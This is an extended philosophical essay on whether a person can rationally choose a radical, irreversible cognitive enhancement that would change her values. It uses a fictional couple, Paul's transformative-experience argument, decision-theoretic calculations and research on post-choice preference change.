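# The Enhancement Dilemma: Judging Enhanced Preferences Before Enhancement

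## A wife considers radical cognitive enhancement

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015, revised November 2025) defines enhancements as biomedical interventions that improve human form or functioning beyond what it takes to restore or sustain health. Exercise, glasses and music lessons improve people too, but the philosophical debate concerns a narrower group of methods. The same operation can be treatment or enhancement, depending on its purpose. Surgery to strengthen a cyclist's ankle is treatment if she has injured it, and enhancement if she only wants to win.

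Cognitive enhancement aims to improve abilities such as memory, attention and reasoning. Many arguments about it concern risk, fairness and access, but a different problem arises when the improvement is large enough to change what the person cares about. She can then judge the procedure by the values she has before it or by those she would have after it. It may look like a bad choice by her current values, but it will almost certainly look like a good one by her later values. "Enhancement dilemma" is a convenient label for this problem, though apparently not an established term.

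### Mara and Jonas

A clinic offers Mara a procedure that would make her far more intelligent than any human has ever been. The procedure is safe and irreversible. Her husband, Jonas, will not have it himself. A hundred people have already had it, and 97 say they do not regret it, though many have left their partners and their work. Regret here means judging that one should have chosen otherwise, so a recipient can miss her old life badly and still not regret the choice.

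Mara and Jonas are fictional, and the figures in their case are invented, since no radically enhanced people exist. The details are chosen to set aside some easier questions. Because the procedure is safe, Mara cannot settle the matter by pointing to surgical risk, and because it is permanent, she cannot try it for a year and then go back. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, argues that radical enhancement is harder to think about than parenthood or medical school mainly because nobody has yet lived through it, so there are no mentors or role models to learn from. Mara has a hundred earlier recipients to learn from, which no real volunteer would have at the start, so if she still cannot decide, a lack of predecessors is not the reason.

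The closest published parallels are two scenarios in *Humanity's End* (2010) by the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who opposes radical enhancement. Davies (2016) retells both in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*. In the first, a woman enhances her mind and her partner does not. The pastimes that held them together are now too simple for her to enjoy as she used to, and they may end up rather like an adult and a child, perhaps fond of each other but no longer equals. In the second, both partners enhance. They can still keep up with each other, but their new abilities lead them to different interests, and they lose their common ground anyway.

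*From Humanity to Posthumanity* (Falao, 2016) recounts how Agar introduces these stories with an example of childhood sweethearts. Ten-year-old Johnny loves model aeroplanes and has a crush on Mandy, who loves them too. Thirty years later, he has probably lost interest in both Mandy and the aeroplanes. Growing up widened the range of things that could interest each of them. Agar expects a comparable jump in an adult's intelligence to have a similar effect.

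Davies is less sure. He finds no positive reason in Agar to think that two people who enhance to the same degree would drift apart, and he points out that an unequal couple would still have sport, sex, conversation, food and travel. But he concedes that radical enhancement would open a wider gap than any couples have had to live with so far. That mixed prediction seems fair, so in Mara's case many of the hundred recipients, but not all, have left their partners. Her case is the first of Agar's two scenarios, with the outcomes filled in and the 97 favourable reports added. Agar thinks that her present attachments give her strong reason to refuse, but that is a separate argument with its own difficulties.

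Stoner (2020), in *Stable Strategies for Personal Development*, discusses another related case, from a short story by Eileen Gunn. Margaret, an office worker, buys radical genetic enhancements to help her get a middle-management job. Readers can see that the enhancements are unlikely to improve her life, so her choice is probably a mistake. Mara's choice is harder to judge because it is less foolish.

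### Preferences, values and standpoints

A preference ranks one option above another, as when Mara prefers a Sunday walk with Jonas to a Sunday alone with a book. A value is something she thinks worth caring about, and it usually explains many of her preferences. She values her marriage, which is why she prefers the walk and would turn down a better job in a distant city. People often lose preferences without noticing, but losing a value is more serious, at least when they see it coming. Davies gives the example of a young radical who worries that she will grow up to be a ruthless capitalist like her father. Even if the older woman would be content, the younger one has reason, by her own values, to try to avoid becoming her.

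A standpoint is all the beliefs, values and preferences a person judges from at a given time. Mara's earlier standpoint is the one she has now, before the procedure, and from it the broken marriages among the recipients look like a serious loss. Her later standpoint is the one she would have afterwards, when the same marriages might look like something people outgrow.

Mara's procedure is clearly a radical enhancement under Agar's definitions, which Blackford quotes. Moderate enhancement raises an ability to a level within or near the present human range, as when genetic modification gives someone the prowess of a current elite athlete. Radical enhancement raises an ability far beyond what is now possible for human beings. A radically enhanced person would dramatically exceed the intellect of Albert Einstein, the sprinting of Usain Bolt or the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who lived from 1875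 to 1997. The border between the two is blurred, and Blackford allows that people could argue about how to classify a drug-assisted 100 metres in 9.2 seconds, but not about someone who runs like a cheetah.

Admittedly, what is "now possible" changes over time. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Truly Human Enhancement*, Agar's later book, raises the objection that computers have already taken human intellectual powers far beyond anything possible at the end of the eighteenth century. Could an Agar of that time have justly condemned them? One reply is that a desktop computer is not a biomedical intervention, so the usual definition of enhancement excludes it. That reply is a little convenient, and it would not cover a computer implanted in the skull. For Mara, it hardly matters which century sets the standard, because her difficulty comes from how much the procedure would change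 what she cares about.

Mara's case only partly fits the usual account of enhancement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, enhancements target particular capacities and traits rather than whole persons, so they bring trade-offs between capacities. Mara's clinic also targets one capacity, but if greater intelligence changes her values, it also changes how she would weigh those trade-offs.

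### What the technology can do now

Nothing like Mara's procedure exists. Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026), in *Human Enhancement Technologies*, a working paper of August 2026, describe the technologies as being at an early stage, with many of them not yet in general use. Doctors already use implanted stimulators and non-invasive brain stimulation as therapy. Researchers have tested implanted brain–computer interfaces, which connect the brain directly to a machine, in people since the 2000s, and Neuralink first implanted its own in January 2024. These devices are moving towards clinical use in restoring communication and movement. Using such an implant to sharpen a healthy mind was still a prospect when Gordon and Seth (2024) examined the idea in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*. The Stanford Encyclopedia includes drugs intended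 to improve memory and thinking among its standard examples of enhancement, though their inclusion doesn't show how well they work. Even so, when Immordino and colleagues presented one hypothetical technology to each of 5,556 American adults, about 53% said they would adopt it. Among those who read about a health or productivity technology, about 28% refused it at any level of benefit.

### The argument

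The case for thinking that Mara cannot reach a sound judgement has three stated premises.

- **P1.** Any verdict on the procedure comes from the earlier or the later standpoint.
- **P2.** The earlier standpoint cannot tell what the enhanced life is worth.
- **P3.** The procedure itself produces the later standpoint's approval, so that approval cannot vouch for the procedure.
- **Conclusion.** Mara has no warranted verdict on the procedure.

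According to P1, a verdict could come from only two places, and P2 rules out one and P3 the other. The conclusion counts against refusing as much as against accepting. If Mara refuses the procedure because her current life is better, she is comparing it with a life whose worth, by P2, she cannot tell. The step from P2 to the conclusion assumes that she must know what the enhanced life is worth before she can judge the procedure at all. Someone who thinks that a promise to Jonas settles the question will reject that assumption.

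Jonas's view can guide Mara only through something she cares about, now or later, so P1 already covers it as part of one of her standpoints. One way to reject P1 is to look for a standard that belongs to neither standpoint. Blackford examines one candidate in the work of Ted Chu, a writer sympathetic to remaking humanity, who holds that human beings have a cosmic purpose and should create their successors. Blackford doubts that a purpose could bind people regardless of what they want, and suspects that the idea is incoherent. Anyone who believes in objective values will want to reject Blackford's view, but would still have to explain how Mara, with her present mind, could find out what those values imply for a life she has not led.

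P2 draws on L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience. In Paul's sense, an experience is transformative if it teaches a person something she could not learn without it and changes the preferences by which she would judge it. *Cognitive Enhancement as Transformative Experience* applies the idea to enhancement through devices that act on the brain. Mara knows that many recipients left their partners, and she can ask them why. But if P2 is right, she does not grasp what it is like to have such a mind, and so does not grasp how much the gains are worth to the person who has them. It is open to dispute whether this gap in her knowledge is large enough to spoil her judgement.

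P3 can be supported by imagining a pill whose only effect is to make people glad they took it. Every user would recommend it, but the recommendations would not show whether the pill was good, because users would make them either way. Blackford reports a related point Agar makes about enhancement, that a person might choose rashly, and wrongly by the values she had at the time, and still be glad afterwards because her values have changed. Agar uses the example of *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens turn human beings into contented "pod people" without emotions. The pod people are glad of the change, but Agar still thinks it would be a mistake for a human being to join them. Mara's procedure differs from the pill because it is supposed to make her better at thinking, which might be a reason to trust her later approval. The strength of P3, and of any case for giving less weight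 to the 97 reports, therefore depends on how closely the procedure resembles the pill.

The argument also needs an assumption that usually goes unstated.

- **P4.** Both standpoints belong to one person.

If P4 is false, the woman who wakes up in the clinic is someone other than Mara, and her approval is no more Mara's than the satisfaction of a tenant who moves into the house after Mara has gone. Mara would then be deciding whether to let someone else replace her. Davies asks why enhancement would be attractive if the person enjoying its benefits is not "really" me. He means identity in a loose sense, based on the attachments by which people recognise themselves. In that sense, P4 could be false even though the same body, with the same memories, goes home to Jonas.

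### Problems that look similar

Mara would readily act on a judgment she could trust, but she doesn't have one. Her problem therefore differs from weakness of will, as when a smoker believes he should quit but lights another cigarette anyway.

Mara's uncertainty also differs from that of a man considering a knee operation. He may not know whether the operation will work, but he knows that success would mean walking without pain, and better statistics would help him. Bostrom and Ord, in *Reversal Test*, separate two difficulties that he does not face together. Even if a cognitive enhancement were medically safe, its long-term consequences, including the social and political ones, would be very hard to predict, and even someone who knew them all might find it hard to tell whether they were good on balance. Mara has the second difficulty on a domestic scale. If the clinic could show her a complete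 film of her next forty years, she still might not be able to tell whether they were good.

A change of taste is a different case. A child who hates olives can expect to like them at thirty, and nothing she cares about depends on it. At both ages she judges olives by the same standard, which is whether they taste good. Some effects of Mara's procedure could be like this. Davies imagines a music lover who, after enhancement, gives up Bach for music more complex than anyone can now conceive, but remains a music lover. The dilemma begins when the standard changes. Mara would now give up a great deal to protect her marriage, but after the procedure she may be content to have left it.

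## Can the enhanced life be judged in advance?

According to P2, Mara cannot tell before the procedure what the enhanced life is worth. If so, she lacks a utility for it, which the usual theory of rational choice requires. A utility is a number showing how much a person values an outcome. On this theory, a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Mara can put a rough number on another forty years with Jonas, but she may have no number for life after the procedure.

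### Paul's argument

The philosopher L. A. Paul opens her book *Transformative Experience* (2014) with a chapter called *Becoming a Vampire*. Someone has a single chance to become a vampire, painlessly and permanently. All her friends have already done it. They used to be people much like her, and they now report that life has a meaning it never had before, though she would have to become a vampire herself to understand. (They drink the blood of farm animals, so she need not worry about killing anyone.)

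Paul thinks this person cannot choose in the way she would naturally want to, by imagining both lives and picking the one she prefers. In a talk for the website Edge, Paul illustrates part of the difficulty with a smaller case. A traveller in Thailand can have pineapple for breakfast, which she likes, or durian, which she has never tasted. Some people call it the king of fruits and others find it disgusting. Until she tries durian, she cannot know which flavour she prefers, because she cannot assign a value to its taste. Eating it is epistemically transformative, since it teaches her something that no description could. The stakes are low enough, though, that she can choose by tossing a coin.

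Becoming a vampire is also personally transformative, because it changes what she wants. This makes the decision more consequential, and it means that asking her friends cannot settle it, since they judge their new lives by the preferences of vampires and she has to decide as a human being. Paul's real-life example is a deaf adult who has built much of his life around the Deaf community and is considering a cochlear implant. He does not know what hearing is like and could not find out by thinking about it more carefully. Learning to hear would also change much of how he lives.

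Paul accepts that friends and scientists can supply useful information, but she argues that this information is always incomplete. A person could also ignore her own point of view and rely on statistics about how people in general respond. Paul finds that unsatisfying because the person would then be choosing a life without considering what it would be like for her.

Pettigrew (2017) points out in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action* that the argument applies to fewer versions of decision theory than it may seem. Some decision theorists treat utilities as a summary of a person's preferences, so she can choose without first finding her utilities by introspection. Others assess only the choice and ignore the reasoning behind it. On that second view, a man who takes an umbrella because Mary Poppins would have taken one is rational, as long as taking it maximised his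 expected utility. Neither view is much help to Mara, who is still trying to decide.

### Choosing in order to find out

Paul proposes that Mara decide by asking whether she wants to discover who she would become. She may know this even though she does not know what the enhanced life would be like. If she wants to find out, she can rationally accept the procedure for the sake of the discovery. She can rationally refuse on the same basis only if she prefers not to find out. Philosophers call this choosing for "revelation", and it is attractive because Mara can consult the relevant preference now.

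*Choosing to be changed* distinguishes a strong version of the proposal, on which revelation is the only rational basis for a transformative choice, from a weak version, which Paul accepts. On the weak version, revelation is the only basis for someone who wants to decide by what the experience would be like, but other kinds of reason remain available. The paper still objects that revelation is often a poor reason to give the people whom the choice affects. A man who asks his wife why she married him will not be happy to hear that she wanted to find out what it was like. Jonas would have more to complain about if Mara gave that as her reason for risking their marriage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* suggests that Paul could reply that this complaint is moral and would apply equally to choosing out of self-interest. That seems right, but it does not make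 revelation a better reason to give the people affected.

The philosopher Agnes Callard has a different objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports. Revelation gives no way to value one discovery above another. If a second clinic offered Mara a radical enhancement of her emotional life, she would discover a new self at either clinic, so curiosity alone would give her no reason to prefer one. A related difficulty arises even with a single clinic. Few people would agree to be tortured to learn what it is like, however much they enjoy new experiences, because they already know enough about torture to expect something terrible. So anyone who chooses for the sake of discovery seems to be assuming that what they discover will be at least tolerable, which is a rough estimate of its value, and P2 was supposed to rule that out.

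### Applying the argument to enhancement

Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non‑)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, turn Paul's argument against people who present enhancement as the obviously rational course. Their argument has three premises:

- A choice is normatively rational only if the person choosing considers enough substantial information.
- By definition, nobody can get that information about a transformative experience before choosing it.
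- Human enhancements can be transformative experiences, or can lead to them.

They conclude that in some cases it is impossible in principle to make a "normatively rational" decision to enhance oneself, meaning one that is rational by the chooser's own values and preferences. They do not claim that most enhancements are transformative, and they allow that people might have other good reasons to enhance themselves, such as a wish to explore unusual states of mind. They do not want a ban, since people are free to make other transformative choices, such as having children. They would prefer a more elaborate decision process in which other people support the person and share in the decision.

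Since the second premise is true by definition, much depends on the third. Lyreskog and McKeown defend it with a comparison from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asks readers to imagine a being whose mind stands to a human mind as a human mind stands to a beetle's. They add that nobody has ever had an IQ of 500, so there are no data on what such a life is like. They compare this to humanity's position before the first astronauts went into space. Astronauts often describe seeing the Earth from a distance as a profound moral or spiritual change, though Buzz Aldrin came home, found no project worth devoting himself to, and struggled with alcoholism for years. Later astronauts could read such accounts and be less uncertain, but according to Lyreskog and McKeown the experience still transformed them. Mara is like a later astronaut, because a hundred people have gone before her.

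One of their own examples suggests that Mara may not need to know what the experience is like. A game show contestant has to choose between two closed boxes and wants the one with more money. One is orange and fluffy and makes a vague noise, and the other is purple and shiny and makes a loud noise, but none of this helps her choose. Then the host tells her that the purple box always holds the larger prize. She can now choose rationally, they say, although she still has not looked inside. If a recipient of the procedure could give Mara the same kind of information, she could choose well without being able to imagine the enhanced life. The important difference is that the contestant wants money both before and after she opens the box, whereas Mara may come to want something else.

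Lyreskog and McKeown also suggest, in a footnote, that refusing is easier to justify than accepting, because a person who refuses knows what she is choosing. If they are right, the argument against Mara counts more against accepting than refusing. But she can know that her present life is good without knowing whether the enhanced one would be better. Their point works best for someone who is content with a good life even if a better one is possible.

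### What people could not imagine

Paul's claim about what people can imagine should be testable in some way, and interviews provide a little evidence. Tubig and Klein (2024) describe the interviews in *Cognitive Enhancement as Transformative Experience*. They and their colleagues recruited people whose family history or genetic test indicated a risk of dementia. Each had a parent, sibling or child living with dementia, and so had probably thought harder than most about what memory and language are for. The interviewers showed them short videos about imaginary brain devices and then discussed each device with them, including whether it would improve their own lives.

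One video described electrodes that would improve short-term memory. The user might remember a long shopping list without writing it down, or keep track of appointments without a calendar. Her memory would be better than ever, and perhaps better than that of anyone she knew.

Participants could usually discuss the ethics of such devices in general. Some asked for technical details, and others compared the devices with pacemakers, hearing aids or things they had seen in science fiction. But they often hesitated when the conversation turned to what enhancement would be like for them. One person was enthusiastic about getting back the mind they had at 20, but could say only "I have no idea what that would be like" about anything higher. Tubig and Klein call this the "hard to imagine" problem and argue that the participants may have been facing a transformative experience.

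The researchers also consider the more mundane explanation that the videos were not good enough, and that people might have managed with more information or better examples. The interviews cannot show which explanation is right. The finding is preliminary, the paper does not say how many participants had the difficulty, and some of the quotations come from an earlier study of devices for therapy. The memory device is also a very modest enhancement by Mara's standards. Most people can imagine going to the supermarket without a list, so if they struggle to say what a slightly better memory would be like, it may be because nobody had asked them before.

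A case that Tubig and Klein cite from the medical literature gives a better reason to take the problem seriously. A woman known as AJ remembers her own past in extraordinary detail. She describes her memory as a burden, like a film that never stops, running alongside whatever she is doing. An outsider might still envy her, since someone imagining a better memory would probably think of exams and shopping lists and overlook the constant remembering. But AJ could explain the problem in a few sentences, and a reader without such a memory can see why it might be unwelcome.

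### Feelings and reasons

Mara does not know what it feels like to have the enhanced mind, and she may also be unable to follow its reasons. The literature tends to conflate these two sources of ignorance. The vampires in Paul's story claim to have both an indescribable experience and a deeper understanding of reality, but either could occur without the other. Newcomers to durian don't know how it tastes, but eating it would not give them any insight that they can't already follow. An amateur chess player knows what it is like to sit at the board, but cannot see why a grandmaster has given up her queen.

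Suppose a recipient tells Mara that she left her husband because their conversations had become unbearably boring. Mara may not know what that boredom is like. Suppose instead that the recipient says she came to see something wrong with how they had lived, and explains it using ideas that Mara cannot grasp after a week of trying. Feeling the boredom herself would not help Mara understand that explanation.

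In chess, an amateur can solve this problem by watching the grandmaster win, because both agree on what counts as winning. No such result would show Mara that the recipient was right to leave. She might still have reason to trust a mind that is better than hers at everything she can check, but that depends on whether being good at reasoning also makes a mind good at judging how to live.

Paul's argument is mainly about what an experience feels like. Radical enhancement also raises a problem about reasons. Bostrom's beetle, for instance, lacks much more than the experience of a flavour. P2 may therefore have more support in Mara's case than in Paul's own examples.

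### Asking people who know

Many philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little people can know beforehand. Her best-known example is becoming a parent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several replies to it. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who has helped to raise a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Nathaniel Sharadin points to ordinary effects of parenthood, such as losing sleep and money, that many childless people have already felt. Amy Kind thinks people can build up gradually from babysitting to imagining parenthood, though some will be better at it than others.

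Mara also has some relevant experience. She has solved hard problems, and she was once a child with a much less capable mind. But her childhood is not very reassuring as a guide, because at ten she could not have predicted what she would care about now. Tubig and Klein suggest a more practical source of knowledge. A childless friend who lives with new parents and helps with the baby surely understands more about parenthood than a stranger does. Mara could similarly spend a month in a recipient's house. She would still not know how it feels to have an enhanced mind, but she would see what the recipient does all day and how she treats visitors.

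Paul's answer to Harman is that if the earlier experience was similar enough, then parenthood was not transformative for her. This is consistent, but it makes whether an experience is transformative depend on who is having it. Pointing out that the procedure is radical is then no longer enough. One would have to show that nothing in Mara's life has prepared her for it. The replies are weakest for changes like gaining a new sense, where a person may have no similar experience to start from. Gaining a mind far beyond the human range could well be such a change.

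The philosophers Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience, though nobody can describe it. It seems rational to look. The example shows that a person can know the value of an experience without knowing what it is like, and expected utility theory requires only the value.

### Putting probabilities on one's own utilities

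Richard Pettigrew works this idea out in detail in *Transformative experience and decision theory*. He proposes to treat uncertainty about one's own utilities the way decision theory already treats uncertainty about the weather or a job application. Mara lists the utilities the enhanced life might have for her and gives each a probability, instead of looking for a single utility. To do that, she needs evidence about how much she would value the life, which other people may be able to supply even if they cannot convey what it is like.

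In his 2017 paper, Pettigrew imagines someone who is thinking of adopting a child and is sure the application will succeed. He supposes that 10% of parents give parenthood a utility of 10, 60% give it 3, and 30% give it −12. If the prospective parent has no better evidence, she can use those shares as her own probabilities. The expected utility of adopting is then (0.1 × 10) + (0.6 × 3) + (0.3 × −12), or −0.8. If remaining childless has a utility of zero, she should not adopt, even though seven parents in ten are glad to have children, because the other three are unhappy enough to outweigh them. Mara should keep this in mind when she hears that 97 out of 100 recipients have no regrets.

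Paul accepts that the arithmetic works but objects to taking the probabilities from surveys. In her view, someone who does this is no longer deciding for herself, and the choice becomes inauthentic. Pettigrew quotes Paul's warning about a future decided by "Big Data or Big Morality" instead of personal deliberation.

Pettigrew replies that the reader of a survey is trying to find out about herself. Suppose 70% of a large sample value parenthood highly, so she thinks it 70% likely that she would too. If she then learns that the people in the sample differ from her in everything else they value, she will lower her estimate. She would have no reason to lower it if she were just obeying the majority. This seems a good answer, since a person who reads reviews before buying a piano still makes the decision herself. But it works only if the people in the survey resemble the reader, which may be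 harder to establish for Mara than for a future parent.

### Mara's calculation

Suppose Mara has spoken to the recipients and concluded that the enhanced life could have one of three utilities for her. Staying as she is has a utility of 60.

| How she would value the enhanced life | Utility | Probability | Utility × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very highly | 120 | 0.5 | 60 |
| Quite highly | 80 | 0.3 | 24 |
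| Not much | 30 | 0.2 | 6 |
| **Expected utility** | | | **90** |

Ninety is more than 60, so on these numbers she should accept. The probabilities do not have to be very accurate. If the probabilities of the two better outcomes stayed in the same ratio, the chance of the worst one would have to rise from 0.2 to more than 0.6 before staying became the better choice. If all the probabilities stayed the same, the utility of the worst outcome would have to fall from 30 to below −120.

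Mara might still refuse because she is cautious. In *Transformative experiences and choosing when you don't know what you value* (2023), Pettigrew says he no longer accepts expected utility theory and prefers something closer to Lara Buchak's risk-weighted version. In Buchak's theory, a personal risk function turns each probability into a weight, and a cautious person gives less weight to chances of doing better than the worst outcome. Mara is certain of at least 30. She has a 0.8 chance of getting 50 more, and a 0.5 chance of a further 40. If her risk function squares these probabilities, the procedure is worth 30 + (0.64 × 50) + (0.25 × 40), or 72, and she should still accept. If she is more cautious and her function raises them to the fourth power, the procedure is worth about 53, and she should stay as she is. So two people who agree on every utility and probability in the table could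 rationally make different choices.

### Where the probabilities come from

Mara cannot get the numbers in the table from the 97 favourable reports, because someone can be free of regret whether her new life has a utility of 120 or of 61. She would have to ask the recipients how much they value their lives, and compared with what. She would also have to decide which of them resemble her. The philosopher Sarah Moss makes this a condition of knowing the probability at all. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of her example, half of all mothers describe childbirth as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who has not ruled out declining one does not know that her own chance is a half. Similarly, if most of the hundred recipients were single or unhappily married when they went to the clinic, Mara cannot simply assume that their average applies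 to her.

Pettigrew rejects Moss's argument, partly because he thinks it abandons what was distinctive in Paul's challenge. He has a point, since choosing the right comparison group is a familiar problem with any medical statistic. But Mara still has to choose one, which is harder when she does not know which of her present traits will matter after the procedure. Her own hunches may not help much, since Lyreskog and McKeown cite work suggesting that people are generally not very good at predicting what will satisfy their preferences.

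The first volunteer would be much worse off than Mara because she would have nobody to ask. She could still write down some utilities and divide the probability equally between them, but the result would depend on which ones she happened to list. With 120, 80 and 30, the average is about 77, and she should accept. If she adds the possibility that the enhanced life might be a misery worth −200, the average falls to 7.5, and she should refuse. She can calculate an answer using the theory, but the theory provides no reason to trust it. P2 therefore looks roughly correct for a real first volunteer, but it is too strong for Mara, who has some evidence of how much she would value the enhanced life, even if she cannot imagine living it.

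### Whose utilities are they?

That evidence concerns her later utilities. The 120 in the table is how much Mara would value the enhanced life after the procedure, while the 60 for staying is how much she values her life now. She might now value the same three lives quite differently, because in many of them she has left Jonas. If she now gives them 50, 40 and 30, their expected utility is only 43, so she should stay.

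It also isn't obvious that the two sets of numbers belong on one scale. Utilities represent how a person ranks her options and how strongly she prefers one to another, but the size of the unit is arbitrary, as with degrees Celsius and Fahrenheit. Halving all of Mara's later utilities would leave her later preferences unchanged, but it would lower the procedure's expected utility from 90 to 45 and change the advice. Before she can use the table, Mara needs a way to compare the two scales, and she also has to decide how much her later values should count against her present ones.

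The probabilities also come from people the procedure has already changed. If the procedure worked like the pill that makes people glad they took it, Mara's table would look the same however bad the recipients' lives were. So she can use their testimony to answer P2 only if she has an answer to P3.

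## What the rarity of regret shows

The rarity of regret is good evidence that the procedure was not bad for Mara's recipients if most of them would have regretted a bad one. If they would have been glad either way, as with the pill, it is no evidence at all. According to P3, the recipients' approval is not evidence that the procedure is good, because the procedure produces that approval. But a good restaurant also produces its customers' approval, by feeding them well, and nobody discounts their reviews for that reason.

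### What 97 reports are worth

Mara can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose the procedure either improves every recipient's life or makes every recipient's life worse, judged by the values they had before it. If it improves their lives, each of them has a 0.98 chance of reporting no regret, since a few people regret even good choices. If it makes their lives worse but leaves their values unchanged, the chance is 0.30, because most of them would notice the damage. If it makes their lives worse and also replaces their values, the chance is 0.95.

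Evidence supports one hypothesis over another to the extent that the first made it more likely. If harmed recipients would keep their old values, a report of no regret is 0.98 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.3, times as likely from a good procedure as from a bad one. A report of regret is 35 times as likely from a bad one. Treating the hundred reports as independent, Mara can multiply the ratios together:

(0.98 ÷ 0.30)⁹⁷ × (0.02 ÷ 0.70)³ ≈ 1.7 × 10⁴⁵

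No sensible doubt could survive odds of that size, except perhaps a doubt about whether the clinic had made the reports up. If a harmful procedure would replace recipients' values, however, the same reports are almost worthless:

(0.98 ÷ 0.95)⁹⁷ × (0.02 ÷ 0.05)³ ≈ 1.3

Each favourable report now multiplies the odds that the procedure is good by only 1.03. All 97 together multiply them by about 20, and the three regrets divide them by almost 16. If Mara first thought a good and a bad procedure equally likely, she should now put the chance of a good one at about 57%.

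Raising the probability that a bad procedure leaves someone without regrets from 0.95 to 0.97 makes the reports count slightly against the procedure. A bad procedure would then leave 3% of people with regrets, which is exactly the rate Mara has seen, whereas a good one should leave only 2%.

| Chance of a no-regret report if the procedure made lives worse | Odds that the procedure is good, starting from even odds |
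|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.7 × 10⁴⁵ to 1 |
| 0.80 | about 350,000 to 1 |
| 0.90 | about 31 to 1 |
| 0.95 | about 1.3 to 1 |
| 0.97 | about 0.8 to 1 |
| 0.98 | exactly 1 to 1 |

The reports are surprisingly hard to discredit. Even if 80% of harmed recipients would deny any regret, 97 denials in 100 reports would still be overwhelming evidence for the procedure. To dismiss them, a critic would have to find something that would hide regret in well over nine-tenths of the people the procedure harmed.

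Mara does not know which kind of harmful procedure to worry about. Suppose she starts with a 50% probability that the procedure is good, 25% that it is harmful but leaves values alone, and 25% that it is harmful and replaces them. After the reports, the probability that it is good rises to about 72%. The probability of harm that leaves values alone falls almost to zero, but the probability of harm that replaces them rises slightly, to 28%. The reports therefore reassure her only about harm that its victims would recognise.

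The assumption that the reports are independent is also generous. If the recipients meet every month and talk one another out of their doubts, a hundred reports could provide little more evidence than a handful.

### Changed values and getting used to things

Replaced values badly weaken Mara's evidence because recipients can report honestly and accurately and still have no regrets. A recipient who no longer cares about her marriage may remember it perfectly, describe its end truthfully and find nothing to regret. More careful questions would not help, because she would answer them all according to her present values. Her husband might notice a loss that she did not, as some spouses of brain stimulation patients have.

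People can adapt without changing their standards. A recipient might value marriage as much as ever but get used to living without hers. The psychologists Gilbert and Ebert say people are especially good at reinterpreting what has happened to them so that they feel better about it. Mara's procedure may leave more room for this because it is irreversible.

Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues provide some evidence for this in *Happily Hopeless*. They followed patients who had just had a colostomy or ileostomy, after which waste leaves the body through an opening in the abdomen. Thirty had a permanent opening, and 41 had one that surgeons might later reverse. A week after leaving hospital, the two groups reported similar satisfaction with their lives. By six months, the permanent patients were more satisfied than those still living with a reversible opening, despite having the worse prognosis.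 Their average satisfaction had risen from 4.06 to 4.52 on a seven-point scale, while the other group's had fallen from 4.44 to 3.95, though that fall could have been chance.

The study was small, and the researchers could not randomize patients, although anatomy mostly determines who gets a reversible operation. If the finding applies to Mara's procedure, its permanence would make recipients more content without making the procedure any better. But contented people can still have regrets. The researchers left the statement "If I could live my life over, I would change nothing" out of their satisfaction score because they thought it would mean something peculiar to a person with a new disability. A patient could be quite satisfied with her life and still wish she had never needed the operation.

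Health economists face this problem when they measure quality of life with an illness, because they have to decide whom to believe. *Whom should we ask?*, which reviews their arguments, lists adaptation among the reasons for consulting the general public instead of patients. It also cites the "happy slave", who prefers slavery but still has interests that slavery damages. *It must be awful for them* gives a less suspicious explanation of why patients and healthy people disagree. They may judge an illness from different starting points, in which case neither group is necessarily overvaluing or undervaluing life with it. For Mara's purposes, it is enough that a recipient could adapt equally well to a loss she had been right to fear. Whether a preference formed in this way deserves less authority is a separate question.

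### Toasters and art prints

A person who has given up her marriage for a procedure also has a motive to believe that it was worth it. The classic evidence for this kind of self-justification is an experiment in the psychologist Jack Brehm's 1956 paper *Postdecision Changes in Desirability of Alternatives*. Participants rated eight products worth about $15 to $30 each, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio. They then chose between two of them and rated the products again. They tended to rate the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower.

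Psychologists attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and attitudes conflict. A person who has turned down a good toaster feels better if she decides it was not so good. Researchers repeated the experiment for half a century and got much the same result.

Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the result would appear even if nobody's preferences had changed. Suppose John ranks a Monet print slightly above a Van Gogh, but takes the Van Gogh when offered the choice. His ranking probably overstated how much he liked the Monet. If he ranks the prints again, the Van Gogh will tend to move up, because the second ranking is another imperfect measurement of the taste he had all along. The prints that experimenters classed as "chosen" were therefore already likely to rise in the second ranking, and the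 "rejected" ones to fall.

Chen and Risen tested this with 80 students, who ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the prints they had first placed seventh and ninth. For the half who chose before the second ranking, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. The other half chose after both rankings, so their choice could hardly have affected the rankings, but their prints still moved apart by 1.75 places. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

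Alós-Ferrer and Shi later showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that the mathematical proof accompanying this criticism was incorrect as stated, although they recovered part of it. The students' rankings do not depend on the proof.

Better-controlled experiments suggest that the effect is real but smaller than psychologists had thought. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, pooled four of these experiments and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, less than half the 0.61 in an earlier analysis of the traditional experiments. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, estimated the effect at 0.40 from 43 controlled studies with 2,191 participants. Johansson et al. (2013) also found that choices could affect later preferences, using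 experiments on "choice blindness", in which a researcher secretly swaps the option a participant has picked for the one she turned down.

Other experiments have not found that choosing something makes people like it more. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) offered people in the UK pairs of lotteries with real money at stake. They randomly made one lottery obviously better or worse than the other, so they knew in advance which one people would take. People were no more likely to choose a lottery later if they had taken it than if they had turned it down. This is evidence against a general tendency to like whatever one has chosen, but we can learn little from it about difficult choices, because nobody needs to justify taking an obviously better lottery.

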